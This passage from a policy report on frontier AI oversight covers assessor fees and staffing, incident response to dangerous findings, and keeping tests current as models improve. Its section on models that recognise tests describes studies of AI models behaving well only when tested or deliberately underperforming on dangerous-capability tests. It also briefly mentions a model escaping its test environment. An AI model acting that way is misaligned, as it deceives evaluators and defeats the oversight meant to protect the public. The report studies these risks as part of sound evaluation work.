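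4. In return, the agency agrees to performance goals. For most new drugs it aims to finish 90% of standard reviews within 10 months of accepting the application, and 90% of priority reviews within six.
5. The law expires every five years. Before each renewal the FDA negotiates the goals with the industry, then sends the result to Congress.

#### What the fees achieved

The FDA hired about 600 more reviewers in the first five years of charging drug companies user fees. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Daniel Carpenter, the FDA historian, and three colleagues found in 2003 that the number of staff explained the faster reviews better than the source of their pay. Congress could probably have achieved the same speed by paying for the reviewers itself,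 but it had not done so.

#### Whether they made drugs less safe

The evidence is mixed. The same auditor found that, of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began, 3.1% were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. So few drugs were withdrawn that such a small difference could be due to chance.

In 2008, Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn later, or to need a severe new warning, than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some figures but stood by their main finding. The study doesn't prove that hurried work caused the problems, because reviewers may be more likely to need the time up to the deadline for difficult drugs. Even so,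 it is a good reason to worry more about the deadlines than about the payments.

On the other side, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved at least 140,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Even if those numbers are roughly right, they don't transfer to AI, because few people would gain as much from getting Heron a month early as a sick patient gains from getting a drug a year early.

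The restriction on spending did clearer damage. For the first ten years, during which Vioxx reached the market, the FDA could not use the fees to monitor drugs already on sale. The auditor found that the agency's other activities had lost staff and money while reviews gained both.

#### Fees for an AI assessor

If the six companies that signed the White House Accord split IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay $14 million a year, which they could easily afford. That is about the same as the fees for three drug applications.

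Fee income would be less secure for an AI assessor than for the FDA, which collects from hundreds of companies and can ignore a threat from any one. An AI assessor with six equal payers would lose a sixth of its income if one dropped out, so the fee has to be compulsory. The law could copy the drug system's annual fees and minimum level of public funding, and let the assessor spend on monitoring from the first day. The companies should have no part in negotiating deadlines, which the law could leave Congress to set after hearing from everyone.

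Industry fees don't protect an agency from staff cuts by its own government. In April 2025 the US health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, even though company fees paid for much of the agency's work. The department said it had spared drug reviewers, but they lost many of their support staff.

### How many reviewers are enough?

Suppose a government assessor has to review 30 covered releases a year, and each review lasts 30 days. The average number under way at once is:

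30 × 30 ÷ 365 = 2.47, or about 2.5

If each review needs eight people full time, the assessor needs 20 reviewers. At $350,000 each, they would cost $7 million, which is most of CAISI's regular budget.

Suppose releases double to 60 a year. About five reviews are under way at once, and the assessor needs 40 reviewers. If it still has 20, it could put four people on each review and do about half the work on each, or it could keep the teams at eight and let a queue form. Twenty people can finish about 30 full reviews a year, so after one year some 30 models would be waiting, and a developer joining the queue would wait another year. No government would hold back a popular model that long, so in practice the assessor would cut back each review.

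Clustered launches strain an assessor's staff even if the yearly total doesn't change. Developers watch each other and often launch within days of a rival. If six of the year's 30 models arrive in the same week, the assessor needs 48 people that month. With 20 people, it can run two full teams, so it finishes the first pair of models on day 30 and the last pair on day 90. Under a rule that lets a model go on sale once the review deadline passes, four of the six would launch without a full review.

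Releases would sometimes bunch up even if developers set their dates independently. If the 30 releases arrive at random through the year, three or more reviews will overlap about 45% of the time, and 20 people can't fully staff three. To have enough reviewers about 96% of the time, the assessor needs five teams, or 40 people, twice the number needed for the average workload.

A total of forty is still too low, because reviewers take holidays and fall ill, and the calculation leaves out everyone who builds tests, reads incident reports or runs the computers. An assessor could keep about 30 permanent reviewers and a list of cleared specialists at the national laboratories and universities who have agreed to come for a month at short notice. IFP mentions existing arrangements for borrowing staff from other agencies and outside institutions. These arrangements would cover a busy month but not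 a permanent doubling of releases.

### When a test finds a danger

The reviewers' work is only useful if somebody can act on it. Suppose that on day 12 of Heron's review, the testers find that it can take over a control program used by hundreds of water companies. They need to do these things, most of them within a day:

1. Call a named security officer at Heron's developer, who keeps the model from spreading any further and suspends any partners who already have it.
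2. Give the flaw to a government team that can confirm it on a real copy of the program.
3. Tell the people who maintain the program, so that they can write a repair.
4. Warn the water companies. If no attacker is using the flaw, this can wait until the repair is ready. If someone is, the companies need to disconnect the program immediately.
5. Check how many companies have installed the repair, and tell whoever decides on Heron's release.

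All of these people should have the contact details they need before day 12. The testers also need permission in advance to share a classified finding with a software maintainer who has no security clearance and may be a volunteer in another country.

#### How a warning travels

Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse for the cyber part of this work, which the White House (2026) launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. According to the law firm Steptoe, Gold Eagle's members are the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security secretaries, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the NSA and of CISA, the federal agency that defends civilian networks. They are supposed to stop agencies from scanning for the same flaws twice, confirm the flaws found, and decide which to repair first. SecurityWeek's *White House Launches AI-Driven ‘Gold Eagle’ Vulnerability Coordination Initiative*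 describes a shared pipeline between the maintainers of open-source software and the companies that run critical infrastructure.

Gold Eagle's warnings would reach water utilities through WaterISAC, an organisation the utilities use to share warnings about threats. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) says that the organisation takes part in Gold Eagle and will pass useful information to its members, who can also apply to join Gold Eagle directly. Hospitals have a similar sharing centre, but Steptoe's list includes nobody from the health department, so a warning about hospital equipment depends on another member recognising its importance.

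The White House says Gold Eagle is already receiving and ranking flaws, but its announcement omits how many and how long repairs take. There was reason to doubt readiness before the launch. IFP reports that CISA, the agency responsible for defending infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, despite the widespread alarm the model had caused.

Gold Eagle handles only software. If the testers found that Heron could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, there would be no fix to send out, and a detailed public warning would reveal the method. The developer would have to block the ability, and the testers would need a short list of cleared people to contact at the health department, the FBI and the companies that make DNA to order.

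#### The PHP emergency

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites, tested defenders in October 2026. Researchers had found the flaws using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported that month. On 21 October the NSA and the FBI told organisations to update PHP immediately or take their systems offline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*). Six days later CISA gave federal agencies until that Thursday to fix the flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*).

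The warning was fast and clear, but on 16 November, nearly four weeks later, attackers were still using one of the flaws against network security equipment whose owners had not updated it. In some cases they installed software that destroys data, according to *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways* (Jones, 2026). CISA can set deadlines for federal agencies but not for most private companies, and a small company may have nobody who knows how to install the update.

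#### Preparing the people who get the warning

Anthropic devotes half of its June 2026 framework to this problem. It wants governments to pay for engineers to work at water utilities, regional hospitals, school districts and other organisations that can't afford a security team. The engineers would start with simple jobs, such as listing what equipment an organisation owns and installing overdue updates. Given the PHP attacks, this looks like the best value of the company's proposals.

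Anthropic also wants CISA and similar bodies to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as they do now, each in under seven days. The main public list of software flaws gained roughly 48,000 entries in 2025. If ten times as many arrived each year and each took seven days to handle, about 9,000 would be open at any time. People can't handle that many by hand, so the plan depends on AI tools that write and check repairs, and on operators being able to install those repairs without breaking anything. Anthropic proposes binding schedules for infrastructure operators to install them, adjusted for each industry because a power station can't restart its control system as easily as an office can restart its email.

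Some attacks will succeed anyway, so the company proposes a reserve of the specialised controllers and relays on which power and water systems depend, because replacements can take a long time to arrive. For a biological attack, it proposes stocks of reusable respirators for essential workers, monitoring that can detect a pathogen nobody has seen before, and live drills. After any major biological incident, a public review would set legal deadlines for fixing what went wrong.

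Anthropic sells the kind of model that makes these defences more urgent, but taxpayers would pay for most of them. Anthropic gives no total cost. But nearly all the measures would also help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics, and they would still work if the dangerous model came from a developer that ignores American law. The framework is weakest on loss of control, where Anthropic admits that ideas for public preparedness are much less developed.

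#### Plans and exercises

In July 2025, the AI Action Plan directed federal agencies to add AI to their emergency plans. Ten months later, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop, was subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space", which suggests that the work was still at an early stage. Another set from the same day, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and goes in every direction, from incident reporting, which is formal notice to an authority. A government that does both well may still lack staff who are ready to respond to an incident.

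Other countries have similar gaps. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were fairly well prepared in their institutions and organisation. The countries did worse on testing and checking compliance, and the gaps were particularly evident in emergency response, reviews after incidents, and cross-border exercises. The results are probably somewhat too gloomy, because they rely on public information up to August 2026 and a country with a good secret plan would look unprepared. However, hospitals can't use a plan they don't know about.

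Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, has published a framework for AI incidents based on the assumption that they are inevitable. It covers whether an operator can see what an AI system is doing and can contain it. Operators need both abilities before an incident occurs, because without them they can't tell how far the damage has spread and may have to shut everything down to be safe.

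The United States has rehearsed at least part of a response. In June 2024 CISA brought government agencies and companies together for a four-hour simulated attack on a system that used AI (SecurityWeek, *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*). Participants worked out what information they could share and how government and companies would work together. CISA held a second exercise that September and used both to write a handbook on sharing information about AI security incidents, which it published in January 2025.

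Those exercises began with an attack already under way. Governments should also rehearse the earlier moment when testers find a danger in a model that the developer wants to launch in two weeks. The exercise should include a small water company as well as the large firms that usually attend. The organisers could call its out-of-hours number on a Saturday night and time how long someone takes to install the repair.

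## Keeping tests and rules up to date as models improve

Frontier models improve faster than most institutions update their procedures, so a standing process needs a schedule for replacing its tests and rewriting its rules. Without one, even an assessor with enough staff, money and emergency contacts may give a new model last year's tests.

### Comparing the clocks

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) into one number. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, through June 2026, held the top score for a median of about seven weeks. Some of them beat the previous leader by less than the margin of error, so models that are clearly better arrive a little less often than every seven weeks.

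The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets a 10-month goal for standard drug reviews, counted from the end of a 60-day filing period, so a company waits about a year. A major new study submitted during the review can add three months. The FAA can take 5 to 9 years to certify a new aircraft type. Its European counterpart, EASA, allows five years for a large aircraft and can extend that, according to its *Aircraft certification*.

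Laws vary more in how long they take. California's S.B. 53 was signed almost nine months after it was introduced, and took effect about a year after introduction. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026. Legislators had added those rules during the negotiations.

| Process | Time | New leading models in that time, at one every seven weeks |
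|---|---|---|
| Government review before release | 30 days | 0 or 1 |
| Interval between EU Model Report updates | 6 months | 3 or 4 |
| Standard FDA review, with the filing period | 12 months | 7 |
| S.B. 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months | 7 |
| FAA certification of a changed aircraft | 3 to 5 years | 22 to 37 |
| AI Act, from proposal to enforcement | 5 years and 3 months | 39 |
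| FAA certification of a new aircraft type | 5 to 9 years | 37 to 67 |

### How far the frontier moves during a review

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Since then the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, Epoch AI estimates, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves:

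- 14 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 1.2 points, during a 30-day review;
- 7 points during a six-month reporting interval; and
- 14 × 10 ÷ 12, or about 11.7 points, during a ten-month drug-style review.

The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. But Epoch AI notes that, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. If that still holds, the longest task a frontier model can manage grows by about 17% during a 30-day review, to 2.6 times its original length in six months and to five times in ten months.

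Suppose a regulator had begun a ten-month review of GPT-5 when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. By the time the review ended in June 2026, six other models would have held the top score. Two days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162. However good its findings about GPT-5, the regulator would have learned little about the models people were using by then.

The index measures general ability on benchmark tasks, not safeguards, honesty or potential for harm. A highly specialised model can score low but be very capable in its own field, so a model trained for biology could be dangerous even with a modest score. Epoch publishes a separate cyber index, based partly on benchmarks that the general index leaves out. Danger also doesn't necessarily rise evenly with the score. A one-point gain might get a model past the last obstacle to making a pathogen, and the next ten points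 might make no difference.

### How tests lose their value

#### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the best model scored 0.50%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

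ARC-AGI-3 was designed to be hard for AI, but on the adapted setup it stayed hard for only about six months. It is not a safety test, but a test of hacking ability could become too easy just as fast.

Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, linking a model's index score to its expected result. Suppose a hacking test follows this one, where *x* is the index score:

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3(*x* − 160)))

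A model at 150 gets 5%, one at 160 gets 50%, one at 170 gets 95% and one at 180 gets 99.8%. Moving from 160 to 170 adds 45 percentage points, but moving from 170 to 180 adds fewer than 5, a difference that a few badly worded questions could hide. If the frontier advances 14 points a year on this scale, the best models would go from 5% to 95% in about 17 months.

Very low scores are as uninformative as very high ones. When every model scored below 1% in March, nobody could have told from those scores how close the next generation was to solving the games.

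#### Leakage into training

Test questions, or close copies of them, can end up in a model's training data. If a model can solve 60% of a 100-task test without having seen the answers, but has memorised 20 of them, it will score about 68%. ARC Prize keeps some of its games hidden to prevent such leaks. Developers can also inflate a score without seeing the questions, by training heavily on the kind of task a benchmark contains. Epoch AI calls the extreme form "benchmaxxing".

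On a test of dangerous ability, leakage makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which wastes effort but errs on the safe side. Leakage does more damage on tests of refusals or honesty, because a developer that has trained its model on the test cases will get a reassuring score that is weak evidence of how the model behaves in other cases.

#### Weak elicitation

Testers can also fail to bring out what a model can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort, on a standard setup and on an adapted one that kept the model's earlier reasoning available between requests. At the "low" level, Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. The adapted setup also cost less, at about $21,000 compared with $38,000.

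The standard setup is useful for comparing companies on equal terms, but a safety assessor needs the higher figure because an attacker will use whichever setup works best.

OpenAI had complained about GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier score on ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet in effect conceded that the test had put the company at a disadvantage. Developers will usually point out a weak setup when a high score helps sales, but they have no such reason to do so when the test measures how much a model helps with nerve agents.

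#### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include two UK AISI researchers, measured how well current models can tell the difference.

The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and showed them to 12 models. After each one, they asked the model up to five questions about whether the transcript was from a test. They chose the questions separately for each model from a pool of 20, because questions that worked well on one model could fail on another. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test, so four out of five gave 0.8.

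The main result is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

These figures probably overstate how often models notice tests unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. They could also be too low if a model concealed that it recognized a test. The scores also depended partly on which model wrote the transcript. Every model rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than other models', and authorship explained about 11% of the variation in scores for the real-use transcripts.

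The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open-weight models, of which 24 recognised tests better than chance. Changing the framing of a set of harmful requests had a significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons, and in the worst case models complied 30 percentage points more often. But a model's ability to recognise tests was mostly a poor predictor of how much its behaviour shifted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models sometimes wrote that they were being tested, but this had little effect on what they did next. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

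That evaluator was right to decline, because a clean report would have misled people. Recognition doesn't invalidate every result, though. If Heron breaks into a simulated network, it has that ability whether or not it knew the network was simulated. Assessors should distrust good behaviour and low scores, and publish a recognition score beside them.

### Replacing the tests

Hassabis wants his standards body to keep its tests secret, update them "perhaps quarterly to start" and drop saturated ones. Quarterly replacement would deal with saturation and leakage reasonably well, and new benchmarks are plentiful. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the group added nine to its collection in one month and 13 the next. But the first nine covered subjects such as cybersecurity, forecasting and physics. A secret test on biological weapons needs specialists with security clearance, and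 few such people are available to write a new one every three months.

Replacing a test also breaks the comparison with older models. If Heron scores 70% on the spring test and its successor scores 40% on the summer one, the successor may be weaker or the test may be harder. Epoch's index solves this by using models scored on several tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on a single scale. An assessor could do the same by also running each new test on a few older models, though this takes extra computing.

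Keeping a test secret also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in it. Assessors could publish each test when they retire it, except for questions that would help an attacker.

#### Automated tests

Software can run thousands of tests overnight, and AI models can mark the answers. That saves staff time but not always money. ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra, at six levels of effort on each of two setups, cost about $359,000 in total, roughly what IFP budgets a year for one government specialist.

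Automation also can't shorten a test that is long by design. In MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch developed with METR, models spend weeks rebuilding real programs from scratch. One such test could take up most of a 30-day review. As models take on longer tasks, assessors will need more long tests. AI markers may share the blind spots of the models they mark, so people should still check a random sample of their marking.

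#### Continuous access

Testing unfinished versions of a model throughout training is the best way to fit long tests into a short review, but the assessor needs continuous access to the model. This approach also requires tighter security and makes the test questions more likely to leak, because the developer gets more chances to see them.

Deeper access might also help when models recognise that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it would with real users. It is too early to rely on this method, because the researchers had built in the behaviour they were looking for, which real assessors can't do.

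### Revising the rules

Thresholds need revision too, and California's annual review is a sensible minimum. At the current rate the frontier will move about 14 points between reviews, so an assessor should also be able to call an early review when a test saturates. Frequent reviews give companies more chances to lobby and make it harder for them to plan. Legislators can limit both problems by fixing the definition of the danger (for example, helping an amateur make a known pathogen) and letting only the tests and numbers change.

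Legislatures should leave those changes to an agency through delegated rulemaking, in which a law sets the goal and the agency writes the details. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold this way, and Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object. American agencies usually have to publish a draft, take comments and answer them, which often takes more than a year. Opponents can then sue, and in 2024 American courts stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A statute should therefore explicitly allow the agency to change thresholds and tests, and to make temporary changes while it takes comments.

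Delegation also moves power from elected legislators to officials, who may listen mainly to the companies they regulate. Publishing the reasons for each change would help, and so would letting the legislature overturn it.

An expiry date on a rule forces a decision that people would otherwise put off. But a law can expire because legislators are deadlocked over something else. The US law protecting companies that share warnings about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks after Congress failed to renew it by 30 September 2025. It is safer to set expiry dates for the evidence a rule accepts. A rule could stop accepting a test as proof of safety after a year, or once a leading model scores above 80% on it. If nobody writes a replacement test, the developer has to find other evidence, and the rule still protects the public.

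### Starting the next assessment early

Writing a good test takes months, so assessors have to start before the model they will test exists. Epoch's trend line reaches about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176, a width equal to nearly nine months of progress.

Suppose experience suggests that models scoring about 176 could take over a well-defended network. The extended line reaches that score in June 2027, but the top of the range reaches it in late December 2026, so the assessor should have its tests ready by December. Some of the work will then be done months too soon, but being late would be much worse. Leading models sometimes arrive ahead of the line. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 162 in April 2026, roughly six weeks before the line reached that level.

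Trends can also break. Extending the older trend of 6 points a year to June 2026 would have given a top score of about 144, nearly 19 points below Claude Fable 5's score. Evaluators should therefore use forecasts to set the date for starting work, then correct that date using tests on unfinished models.

### Faster institutions or slower development

When assessment falls behind, institutions can speed up or developers can slow down. OpenAI's June plan puts the burden on the institutions, since a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Hassabis would let his standards body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if necessary.

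Suppose a set of tests takes a year to write and check, and stays useful until the frontier has moved 10 points. If the frontier moves 14 points a year, the tests stop being useful after about eight and a half months, which leaves three and a half months with no good tests. The assessor could close the gap by writing and checking new tests in eight and a half months, or developers could close it by slowing progress to 10 points a year.

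#### The case for faster institutions

Institutions can often move faster when they have the staff and a reason to. In June 2025 the FDA introduced a programme that aims to review selected drugs in one or two months. It awarded the first vouchers on 16 October and announced the first approval on 9 December, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. Slowing AI development instead would delay useful models along with dangerous ones, and it works only if it covers nearly everyone. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Holding back an American model for longer than that may protect few people if an open one has caught up.

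The FDA's programme also shows the limits of faster review. It didn't shorten the years companies had already spent on trials. Critics complain that the agency's political leaders made the decisions and that its reasons for choosing some drugs remain unclear, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. Aviation has a similar problem. The FAA plans to save time by cutting the number of exemptions and special conditions, Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reports. But less paperwork won't fix the trouble that two of the three Boeing types now facing long delays have had with their engine de-icing systems.

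#### The case for slower development

Hassabis argues that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it, and that the risks are manageable only if developers allow enough time. More staff can't make cells grow faster in a laboratory trial or reveal hidden incidents sooner. In the example above, if a second team started six months after the first, the two could together deliver a new set of tests every six months. But each team would still be writing tests for models a year away, whose abilities nobody can describe with confidence. If AI takes over more of the research, models will change even more in that year.

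A slowdown is possible for at least a short time. OpenAI halted its most advanced training for 11 days in September, a period in which the index rises about 0.4 points at the average rate. A longer slowdown across several companies would need a government to set the terms and check compliance, partly because rivals who agree among themselves to hold back products may break competition law. Slowing only releases would be easier to check, but the developer's own staff could keep using the stronger model to build the next one.

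Most of the present gap comes from too few staff and slow rulemaking, so governments should fix those first. They should also decide now what happens when a test expires with no replacement, because a company with a finished model will resist any rule written at that point. The developer could limit the model to vetted users, and restrict its own staff's use of it, until assessors had a working test for the danger the expired one covered. Stopping training should require stronger evidence, such as a model getting out of its test environment or a developer being unable to monitor it. If the biology tests expired just before Heron's successor was ready, only vetted users would have access to the successor at first, and its developer would have a good reason to help pay for new tests.
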